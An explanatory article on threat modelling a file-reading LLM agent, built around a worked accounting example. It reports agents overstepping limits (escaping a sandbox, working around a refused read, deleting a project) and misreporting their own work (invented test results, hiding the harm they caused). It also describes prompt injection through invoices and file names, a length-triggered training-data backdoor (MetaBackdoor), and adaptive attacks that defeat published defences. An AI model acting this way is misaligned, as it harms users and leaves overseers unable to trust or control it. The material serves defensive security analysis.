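# Threat modelling an untrusted language model that reads local files in a continuous loop

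## The loop and the parts of a threat model

A large language model is a program that takes text and generates more text. It cannot open a file by itself, so developers write an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The harness builds the model's input, receives its output and runs a tool, such as reading a file or searching a folder, when the output contains a request for one. If the harness also feeds each result back to the model and calls it again, the two can work through a long task step by step. Most people call the model and harness together in this loop an agent. Coding assistants work this way, as do programs that sort paperwork or watch a folder for changes.

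Threat modelling is the part of software security that looks for ways a design can fail before anybody exploits them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system "to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Most of the method is older than language models, and most of it applies to them, except the assumption that a program's next action follows rules its author wrote. In an agent, the model's output determines which file is read next, and nobody can say in advance which file that will be.

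### The example

Ana keeps her accounts on a laptop, where a program uses a language model to check them in a loop. Each full pass through the loop is a cycle, and the program runs one cycle a minute, or 1,440 a day. It may list, search and read files under /home/ana/accounts, and it may append text to one report. Invoices from outsiders arrive in the inbox subfolder, and the report syncs to a drive that an outside accountant can see. A provider hosts the model on its own servers, so each call to the model sends data off the laptop.

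The process can do more than these rules permit. It runs under Ana's user account, so the operating system lets it open nearly any file she can open, including her SSH key, a small file that lets whoever holds it log in to other computers as Ana. A process's reach is the set of files it is technically able to read, whether or not its task needs them.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the program lists the inbox at 09:13 and finds a new file, invoice-2207.txt. At 09:14 the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets on one call. The context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, Ana's task, and the results of earlier cycles, including the inbox listing.

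The model then generates a proposal, which consists of a tool name and its arguments. Here the tool is "read" and the argument is the path of the new invoice. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write a proposal as a pair (t, a) in *Authority Is Not a String*, where t is the tool and a is its arguments. At this point the proposal is only text, and nothing has accessed the disk.

Next the harness parses that text into a structured request, checking that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right type. Parsing checks only the form of the request, so a request for the SSH key parses just as well as a request for the invoice.

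The validator now allows or refuses the proposal. For a read, it should check that the path resolves to a location under /home/ana/accounts. Bouras and colleagues point out that a hook that only observes tool calls is insufficient, because the check must be able to stop a call before it runs. If the validator refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call.

If the validator approves, the executor opens the file using operating-system privileges. The operating system separately checks whether Ana's account has permission to open the file, and her account has permission for all of her files.

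Finally, the harness appends the result, called the observation, to the context for the next call. In the notation of Bouras and colleagues, ctx becomes ctx · o. At 09:15 the text of a stranger's invoice is in the context with Ana's instructions, and the harness sends both to the provider.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a commercial agent that works in much the same way: OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. In its example, the model requests a command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs the command, adds the request and the output to its list of items, and calls the model again with the longer list. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Codex keeps every request stateless, so each call resends the earlier items, and the total volume sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If each cycle adds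 c tokens (words or pieces of words), n calls send roughly c·n²/2 tokens. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

If Ana's harness keeps history the same way, one approved read discloses the file repeatedly. The invoice goes to the provider at 09:15, again at 09:16, and every minute after that until the harness drops or condenses it. A Codex turn also ends once the model emits a message for the user, but Ana's program keeps going because a timer starts the next cycle.

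### Four questions, and some vocabulary

Practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the first as "What are we working on?". The others ask what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job. Many people say "building" instead of "working on" in the first question. Shostack objects that "building" includes everything a team has already finished, when the team should look at the part it can still change. Ana's program is so small and new that either wording puts all of it in scope.

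The third question deliberately covers more than fixes. Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Ana could eliminate a risk by removing the search tool, and she might accept that her provider sees her invoices. The risk that remains after she has chosen her controls is called residual risk. The Manifesto phrases the last question as "Did we do a good enough job?", which suits a first attempt. Shostack cautions that "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from the longer term.

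An asset is something worth protecting. Ana's assets include the contents of her accounts, the SSH key and every other secret the program can reach, the accuracy of the report, and the laptop's ability to keep working. An adversary is someone who might damage or take an asset. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five kinds: an outsider who interacts with the agent directly, a malicious content provider, a supply-chain attacker, an insider, and a compromised outside service. The malicious content provider matters most for Ana. This person only has to send an invoice, and doesn't need to use her program or know much about it.

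*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft memo, distinguishes three terms that people still confuse. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. A vulnerability is the characteristic that lets it happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. In Ana's case, the threat is that the SSH key leaves the laptop. A validator that fails to resolve a path before judging it would be a vulnerability. An attack might use an invoice whose text steers the model's proposals, which is indirect prompt injection. The phrase "or otherwise" matters here because a model can propose the wrong file without an attacker, and the key is then just as exposed.

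### The data flow and its six boundaries

The usual answer to "what are we working on?" is a data-flow diagram, a notation from the 1970s. Its symbols represent processes, which transform data; data stores, which hold it; external entities, which the designers do not control; and data flows, drawn as arrows. Security engineers later added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, which marks where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. As Hernan, Lambert and colleagues write in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, "you don't trust what's on the other side". They add that trust is specific, so a person may trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

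In Ana's diagram, the external entities are Ana, the people who send invoices, the model provider, and the accountant. The processes are the harness, the validator, the executor, and the sync program that uploads the report. The stores are the accounts folder, the report, and the rest of Ana's home directory, which is included because the executor's process can read it. The numbers below trace one invoice's text from the outsider who wrote it to any outsider who might read something derived from it.

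| Boundary | What crosses | What nobody may take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Outside content, into files | That the sender is honest |
| B2 | Files, into the context | That the text will act only as data |
| B3 | The context, to the model provider | That the text stays private after it leaves |
| B4 | Model output, to the validator | That the proposal serves Ana's task |
| B5 | Approved proposals, to the executor and operating system | That the path still leads where it led during the check |
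| B6 | The report and other outputs, to outsiders | That it holds only what Ana meant to share |

B6 is the easiest to leave out. Hernan and colleagues describe a sales system whose first diagram shows data going into a database but nobody reading it. The customer had never mentioned a reader, so a designer might well call the reader out of scope. They require every data store in a diagram to have both a writer and a reader. A diagram of Ana's program that stopped at the report would break this rule by leaving out the accountant.

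Another reason B2 is easy to misjudge is that the files are in a folder on Ana's own disk and feel like hers. Bouras and colleagues instead sort an agent's inputs by where they came from. They trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, but not file contents or command output. Since the model takes in both kinds of input, they treat everything it proposes as an untrusted request. This is the reason for drawing B4. Data that came in at B1 can shape the proposal that comes back at B4, and nothing in the proposal marks which text shaped it.

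### STRIDE

Once the diagram is done, someone has to go through it and ask what can go wrong, and people working from memory miss things. Kohnfelder and Garg offered a checklist of six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. Each category is the failure of a property a secure system should have.

| Category | Property it violates | A case in Ana's program |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An invoice carries the name of a supplier who never sent it |
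| Tampering | Integrity | A false figure enters the report |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The program reads a payroll file, and no log shows which proposal led to it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Bank details land in the report and sync to the accountant |
| Denial of service | Availability | An enormous file fills the context and the checks stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An invoice's sender, who has no account on the laptop, causes a read with Ana's privileges |

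Not every STRIDE category applies to every element. Hernan and colleagues check data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service; external entities for spoofing and repudiation; and processes for all six categories. The categories also overlap considerably, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges. For example, a successful elevation of privilege can lead directly to tampering. This overlap does little harm as long as analysts use STRIDE to help find threats rather than to classify them precisely.

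The 1999 memo would have excluded the last row of the table. Kohnfelder and Garg held that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, which leave privileges to the operating system. Ana's program is a desktop application, but it resembles the servers in the memo because it acts on text from strangers. One of the memo's examples of disclosure is a server that handles a client's request under its own identity, which gives the client access to anything the server can access. In Ana's program, the invoice's sender corresponds to the client and the executor to the server.

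### What non-determinism changes

A conventional accounting script, given the same input, opens the same files. A language model may not. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. The temperature T controls how far the draw favours high scores:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For any T above zero, every p_i is above zero. A file path is a sequence of tokens, so its probability is a product of positive numbers, which may be tiny but is never zero. Some services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some sequences, but which ones are ruled out depends on the context, and outsiders write part of it. High temperatures are not unusual. The experiments in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used 1.0 because it is the default at most providers.

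Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the top-scoring token, but this does not remove the variation, at least in hosted models, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points to hardware effects such as concurrency in graphics processors. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, argues that the main cause is server load, because providers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds silent model updates as another cause. Ana controls none of these, so it hardly matters to her threat model which of them is responsible.

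*Validating Formal Specifications* also reports a small experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% in each run. The number of valid test cases was the same every time for 33 of the requirements, although the test cases themselves could differ, and it changed for the other ten. Individual outputs can therefore vary while the overall rate stays steady. The overall rate matters most for most uses, but it is the wrong measure here because a single output is enough to expose a key.

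Perfect determinism would not protect Ana either, because it guarantees the same proposal only for the same context, and her context changes every minute as files arrive. Hernan and colleagues argued long before agents existed that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random still matters, because an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

Suppose Ana tests the claim that the model does not ask for the SSH key. She watches the program for a week, 10,080 cycles, and sees no such request. A statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n when it never occurs in n independent trials. Her result is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one request in 3,360 cycles, or about one every two and a third days. Even that limit assumes that future invoices will resemble the ones that arrived during the test, and an adversary's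 will not.

The second sentence is "no proposal can cause the SSH key to be read". Let F(p, d) stand for the files the executor opens when proposal p arrives and the disk is in state d, with F empty if the validator refuses. The claim is that for every p, and for every d that an outsider could bring about, the key is not in F(p, d). The claim does not refer to the model, so Ana can test it by writing hostile proposals by hand and passing them to the validator with no model running, and no change the provider makes to the model can make it false. A single counterexample refutes it. Any security claim about the program must likewise hold for every output the model could emit, however improbable.

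Bouras and colleagues make a claim of this form about CapScope, the system they built for coding agents. An action runs only if a permission already in the harness covers it, and text the agent reads later cannot add permissions. They also tested CapScope against three baseline arrangements, in 300 runs with planted instructions. The planted action ran in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under each baseline, and in 3 of 75 under CapScope. Some planted actions can still run under the rule, because a planted instruction can misuse a permission the agent legitimately holds. The measured rate applies only to the tasks and attacks tested, while the rule also covers untested attacks, provided its assumptions hold.

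### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim about Ana's key, it contains the harness code that routes every proposal through the validator, the validator and its settings, the executor, and the operating system. The model, its provider, and all invoices are outside the set.

Dehghantanha's *SoK* draws the trust boundary differently. It calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but places its weights and system prompt inside the trusted computing base. The two positions are easier to reconcile if each trusted computing base is defined for a stated claim. The claim "The report lists every overdue invoice" depends on the model working correctly, but the claim "No proposal can cause the key to be read" should not. If the second claim does depend on the model, the design has a fault.

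Keeping the set small is harder than it looks, because every tool has to go through the check. In CapScope, the limits on reading apply only to the dedicated file-reading tool. Search and listing commands pass through a separate wrapper and may inspect paths outside those limits, so Bouras and colleagues advise anyone who needs confidentiality to sandbox the commands as well. Codex has a similar division. Bolin notes that its sandbox covers the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers must enforce their own restrictions. Ana's program can search as well as read, and a search also opens files, so the claim about the key would be false if the validator examined only "read" proposals.

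Even when true, the claim covers only one file, not the accounts, which the program has to read to do its job. The rules allow a proposal to read the payroll file under /home/ana/accounts and a later proposal to append its figures to the report.

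## What read access exposes

A list of assets based on what the task needs would leave out the payroll file, because checking invoices does not require salary data. It would also leave out everything the program can open outside the accounts folder.

### An inventory based on reach

*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, builds a threat model around selected data and examines how that data can be attacked and defended. When a program reads files at a model's request, the safest way to select the data is to start with everything the program can open.

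On Ana's laptop, the task needs only some of the files the rules permit, and the rules permit only some of the files the executor can reach. The rules permit the payroll file although the task doesn't need it, so a proposal to read it can succeed while every component works correctly. The executor can also reach the SSH key, which the rules don't permit, so only the validator blocks a proposal to read it. An inventory of the files the task needs would omit both the payroll file and the key.

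The gap between P and R is large when a program runs under its user's own account, and agents do access files in that gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked for a file in a project and the agent searched the entire home directory.

To build the inventory, Ana finds out which account the executor runs under, then uses that account to list every path it can open. This is more reliable than inferring access from the settings. The list should include attached drives, other people's files with loose permissions, and special files that exist only while the computer runs. Finally, she groups the results by what a reader would gain, because a home directory holds too many files to review one by one.

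| Asset | Typical location | What a reader gains | Can Ana reverse the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key | /home/ana/.ssh | Logins to other computers as Ana | Partly: she can replace the key, but not undo what somebody did with it |
| Model provider's API key, which identifies the paying customer | Harness settings or environment variables | Model calls at Ana's expense | Partly: she can cancel the key, but may owe for the calls |
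| Session tokens, which keep a browser logged in | Browser profile | Use of Ana's accounts, often without a password | Partly: logging out everywhere usually cancels them |
| Payroll, tax returns, customer details | Accounts and documents folders | Facts about Ana and other people | No |
| Contracts, price lists, source code | Documents and project folders | Ana's terms with suppliers; flaws and passwords in code | No, except for the passwords |
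| Old versions and copies | Version history, backups, caches | Data Ana thinks she removed | Same as for the original |
| File and folder names | Any directory listing | A map of what exists and where | No |
| Rules and standing instructions | Harness settings folder | Knowledge of what the validator permits | Partly: she can change the rules |
| Transcripts and logs | Harness data folder | Copies of whatever the program has read | Same as for the data they contain |

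### What a reader gains

Credentials come first in the table because they give access to things not on the laptop. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the incident, Strumpflohner says the packages scanned users' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public pages on GitHub, where programmers store code. The packages were available for about four hours. The timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that two days later, the attackers used stolen access tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts and make private code public.

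Finding every credential is harder than the table suggests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions drawn mostly from building one desktop harness, separates secrets that programs keep in fixed places, such as SSH keys, from secrets that only a file's name gives away. A list of names misses copies whose names end in ".bak" or "(1)". Software also stores credentials where its users do not expect them. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Codex could not use the operating system's protected password store and silently fell back to a plain text file. According to *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), OpenClaw, an agent that people control through apps such as WhatsApp, also keeps access tokens and API keys in unencrypted files.

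Ana can replace an exposed key, but she cannot change an employee's date of birth or salary history. NIST's *Appendix A List of Acronyms*, a glossary, includes "protecting personal privacy and proprietary information" in its definition of confidentiality. Much of the personal data on Ana's laptop is about other people, and accepting a risk, one of Shostack's four responses, is hard to justify when someone else bears the loss. Ana may decide to let her provider see her own tax return, but her employees never agreed to share their pay records with the provider.

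The value of business records depends on who reads them. Ana's accountant may already know what she pays each supplier, but a rival supplier could use those prices to set a quote, and suppliers are the people who send files to her inbox. Source code can reveal flaws in a running website, and it often comes with a settings file, commonly named .env, that contains passwords. A general description such as "the code for the shop" would not mention those passwords.

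Old data is easy to forget because it no longer appears where people work. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most common system for recording versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project. If Ana deletes a password from a file, earlier versions still contain it. Git compresses most of that history, so her program's read tool would return unreadable bytes, but anyone who obtained those bytes could decompress them. Backups also often contain uncompressed copies.

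Even a folder listing discloses information. The name redundancy-letters-october.docx reveals the file's main point before anyone opens it. Names also help an intruder decide what to take. According to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*, the malicious code prompted AI coding agents on victims' machines to inventory sensitive files, and then stole secrets. Harness developers can overlook the need to hide names. According to one report in Zhong and colleagues' collection, the coding agent Cline had a list of files for the model to ignore, but still sent the model the path of every file on it, marked with a padlock symbol. This used more than 30,000 tokens.

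The last files exposed are the program's own, including its validation rules and session transcripts. Knowing the rules helps an attacker choose what to ask for, although a sound validator should work even when its rules are public. Transcripts are a greater concern. Huang notes that OpenClaw's session logs contain full conversation histories and stay on disk indefinitely unless someone sets up log rotation. If Ana's harness does the same and the model read the payroll file in February, its contents will remain in that month's transcript even if the file is deleted in March.

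### Side effects of reading

A program that only reads can damage integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. A practice guide from NIST calls these "the three pillars of information security".

Some paths expose data from running programs rather than stored data. When Linux starts a program, it gives it a set of named values called environment variables, and developers often put API keys in them. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), part of the system's reference manual, describes a file for each running process that contains the variables it started with. Linux checks permission before opening this file, but a program running as Ana usually passes the check for her other programs. If the harness starts with its provider key in a variable, a read tool with no path limits can return the key. Deleting the variable later may not help, because the file still shows the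 starting values.

The Linux man page *environ(7)* explains that a new process inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables, so a key that Ana sets in a terminal also reaches the programs she starts from it. Joshi recommends removing variables with names that suggest they hold secrets before running any command, and giving the harness its own keys through memory or a direct connection between processes.

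A read can also fail to finish. A named pipe looks like a file in a listing but is a channel between two programs. According to the Linux man-pages, opening one normally blocks until another program opens the other end. If Ana's executor has no time limit and opens a pipe that no other program is using, the 09:14 cycle never ends. If another program is writing to the pipe, the executor may take data meant for a different program, because reading from a pipe removes the data it returns. That read changes the outcome of another program's work, which is a loss of integrity.

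Certain device files supply data for as long as a program reads them. Linux lists their size as zero, so checking the size before opening them doesn't prevent an endless read. The program has to count the bytes as they arrive and stop at a limit.

Even an ordinary file can be expensive if it is large. At roughly four characters to a token, a rule that Joshi found undercounts for some providers, a 200-kilobyte text file takes about 50,000 tokens. Ana's harness resends the file on every call while it remains in the context, which adds up to 3 million tokens an hour. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, with no discount for repeated text, one read costs $6 an hour, or $144 a day. A spending cap helps only if the harness checks it often enough. Joshi warns that checking only after a model's reply lets spending exceed the cap while tools run.

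The program's own transcript can make this worse. If it is in a folder that Ana's program searches, a search can return the whole transcript. The harness then adds that result to the transcript, doubling its length, and the next search returns the longer version. If nothing limits the results, 1 megabyte grows to about 1 gigabyte in ten searches. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of a similar failure, in which a component that gathered a task's output began reading its own output file in a loop, wrote 696 gigabytes in 23 minutes and filled the disk.

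Large reads can harm integrity by pushing instructions out of the context. When a harness condenses a long history, the shorter version may omit a rule. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions lost in this way. If Ana's instructions include "never copy bank details into the report", a long enough invoice could help remove that sentence before the next append.

Some files affect integrity because the harness treats them as guidance. For example, coding agents load project memory files, which contain standing instructions, at the start of every session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested malicious versions of these files with two agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, on 36 programming tasks. The files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern, so the experiment does not show that they reliably make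 code less secure. Users would be more likely to notice the file's influence with Claude Code, which mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, than with OpenCode, which mentioned it almost entirely in reasoning that developers may never read. These results don't show whether such a file can change which files an agent reads.

Read access can also give someone write access. Ana's program has no tool for changing another computer, but anyone who obtains her SSH key may be able to change whatever she can change there.

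### Secrets that need replacing, and files that combine

Ana can restore a lost ledger from a backup, but she can't restore the secrecy of a key that an agent has read. Zhong and colleagues write that once an agent reads a secret, "it cannot unread it". All Ana can do is make the exposed key useless by creating a new one, installing it wherever the old one worked and cancelling the old one. She should then check whether the old key was used between the read and the cancellation. In the Nx incident, some stolen tokens still worked two days after the theft.

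Replacing credentials also requires knowing which ones were exposed, and victims often cannot tell. Mondoo's *GHSA cxm3 wv7p 598c*, a copy of the Nx maintainers' advisory, tells affected users to replace their credentials for GitHub and npm (the public registry that distributed the packages) and "anything that may have been in your environment variables". If Ana discovers a flaw in her validator and has no reliable log, she can also use the inventory's credential rows to see what to replace. For payroll and customer data, the only complete protection is to keep them out of reach beforehand.

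Judging files individually can also underestimate what a reader learns. If a spreadsheet lists salaries by employee number and a holiday rota lists names beside the same numbers, the two files together reveal each person's salary, though neither does alone. The model can combine them even if it reads them at different times, because earlier observations stay in its context, and the harness may keep them in a transcript for much longer.

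Labelling sensitive combinations of files in advance is impractical. If Ana's accounts folder contains 340 files, there are 340 × 339 / 2 = 57,630 pairs, before counting larger groups. A validator that checks one read at a time may therefore approve every read that leads to a disclosure Ana would have refused. It is more realistic to rate the whole folder by the most sensitive thing its files reveal together, and to move files the task does not need to a location the program cannot read.

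### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues' study of reports from February 2024 to March 2026 is useful evidence about what goes wrong when agents have access to files. The reports comprise 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 product forum posts, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The study excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

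The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The comparison is a weaker check than a fresh sample would have been, because the same 100 reports had helped define the labels.

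The impact percentages cover the 207 incidents and exploits, each excluding reports where the answer was unknown. Overwriting or otherwise changing files accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. Harm extended outside the project in 42%, affecting system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Ana's program has no tool for deleting or overwriting files, so the figures on leaks and on harm outside the project matter most to her.

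Agents usually did not admit the harm they had caused. In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, in 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8% (figures are rounded). Security researchers reported the cases that users missed, which typically involved silent credential theft. Users could not fully recover in 40% of cases, while recovery took substantial effort in 29% and was easy in 31%.

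For causes, the researchers used all 290 reports and counted each role that contributed.

| Role | Reports | Main causes, with overlapping counts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), unfollowed instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failures (147), rigid policies (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative approval requests (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 roles per report. A typical failure therefore needed more than one thing to go wrong. In one report, a user switched off delete protection so Cursor could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files. The filesystem they built shows a command's effects and holds the changes for review.

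These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. That would require the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, which people don't report. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the products may differ in how many people use them and where those people complain. The share of leaks is especially uncertain. User reports probably miss many leaks, because a copied key is still in its original place and so is harder to notice than a missing folder. Researchers who look specifically for leaks have the opposite effect and raise the share.

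The collection does show that serious failures happen without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues recorded prompt injection in 21 of the 168 reports where the model contributed. The other 147 include cases where agents pursued the wrong goal, searched too widely or ignored an instruction.

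## Why the model's proposals cannot be trusted

Suppose Ana's harness receives a proposal to read the payroll file, which her rules permit but her task doesn't need. The proposal could have any of five causes.

| Cause | How it leads to the payroll file | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | A supplier and an employee share a surname, and the model looks for the supplier's bank details in the wrong file | None |
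| Planted instructions | A note in invoice-2207.txt asks whoever processes it to compare the total with payroll | The invoice |
| A hostile request that the user passes on | Ana pastes in a year-end checklist from an email that seems to come from her accountant | Ana's own message |
| A workaround nobody asked for | The validator refuses a bank statement outside the folder, and the model turns to payroll for the same account numbers | None |
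| A tampered model | The context passes a certain length, and the model proposes the read whatever the invoices contain | Altered training data |

The validator can't distinguish between the causes, because the proposal is the same in every case. The cause still matters to Ana because different causes need different remedies.

A more capable model should make fewer errors, but it may find more workarounds. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of its own agents' security, reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic's models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, catches roughly 83% of such overeager behaviour before it takes effect.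 Four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security firm's co-founder.

An attacker can tamper with the model before Ana runs the program. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack that researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo demonstrated. The attacker adds as few as 90 examples to a model's training data, pairing long inputs with harmful outputs. The model then behaves normally until its input passes a certain length. In one demonstration, the model generated an email call containing the conversation history in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens. After further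 training on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

This attack was a proof of concept, and the researchers warn that its reliability depends on the model and the model's tools. But it suits a continuous loop, because Ana's context grows with every cycle and could reach the trigger length without anyone sending anything suspicious. Attackers also tamper with agent extensions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a security firm's count of 824 malicious or unauthorised skills among about 10,700 in ClawHub, a marketplace for these extensions.

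### Instructions and data in one stream

Planted text that crosses B1 does nothing on Ana's disk, but it can take effect once it crosses B2 into the context. NIST calls this kind of indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking".

Software converts the whole context, including Ana's instructions and the invoice, into one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The model then computes

p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

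which is the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The formula has no separate input for commands. Tokens from the invoice and tokens from Ana's instructions enter the same calculation, and the model's training determines how much influence each has. Harnesses usually insert markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are also part of the sequence. A model can learn to give Ana's part more weight, but nothing forces it to do so.

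Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker typed database commands into a web form, and a careless program copied them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so the database never treats the contents as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that this familiar fix has misled security professionals. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so developers have no equivalent separation to enforce.

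Any text that reaches the context can carry planted instructions. They can be in the body of an invoice, in a document's metadata or hidden text, or in comments in a spreadsheet or source code. A file name enters the context through the inbox listing before anybody opens the file, and a long name can hold a sentence. Search results can include lines from files the model did not request. An error message refusing a request can also return an outsider's words to the context if it repeats the path.

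A trusted tool can return untrustworthy output. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and still loads a README containing planted instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) recounts a demonstration from a Center for Internet Security report in which a coding assistant processed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code and a cloud access key to an outside address. In another case, a company's search tool retrieved planted text from shared documents and calendar entries.

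If Ana's harness looked for a project instruction file in every folder it opened, an outsider could also try to send one to her inbox. She should keep her standing instructions outside the accounts folder so that neither a sender nor the append tool can change them.

### The confused deputy

When an invoice's sender gets Ana's program to read a file with her privileges, security engineers call the program a confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for others with its own privileges, and it is confused when someone with fewer privileges gets it to misuse its own.

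Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and it overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler had ambient authority, meaning it could write to any file in the folder that it could name, without separate permission for each one.

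Hardy's compiler could be fixed because a programmer could tell which file names came from the user and which were part of the compiler. The user could then supply permission along with the name, and the compiler could use that permission when writing the user's output. CapScope applies a related idea to agents. Ana's harness cannot sort proposals by origin this way, because nothing in a proposal shows which part of the context shaped it.

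David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that training, detection and marking data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data, which the underlying technology lacks, so developers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can do. He recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

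He also suggests judging the impact of an injection as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Ana can apply this test by imagining that someone who sends an invoice can use the program's four tools directly, but nothing else on her computer. Even with a sound validator, the sender could copy salaries into the report.

A stricter rule reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. David C credits it to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied literally, the rule would stop Ana's program as soon as the first invoice entered the context, because the invoice's sender has no right to read her accounts. She could adapt it by using a separate model call, with no tools, to extract the amount and date from each invoice. The harness would have to check that it received only an amount and a date, because free text could pass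 on instructions planted in the invoice.

The weakest step in David C's argument is his inference from the architecture that prompt injection will be a permanent problem. Because instructions and data arrive in a single stream of tokens, nothing guarantees that a model will separate them, but it might still learn to do so reliably enough that attacks almost never work. He is not certain himself, writing that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. Experiments are needed to measure how often attacks succeed against trained and defended models.

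### How well training and detection hold up

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough test of published defences, examined twelve, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which measure how well each text worked and use the result to improve the next. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

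Defences that change the prompt did badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Defences that train the model did little better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which adaptive attacks raised to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another trained defence, often by imitating the system-level instructions that the model had learned to obey.

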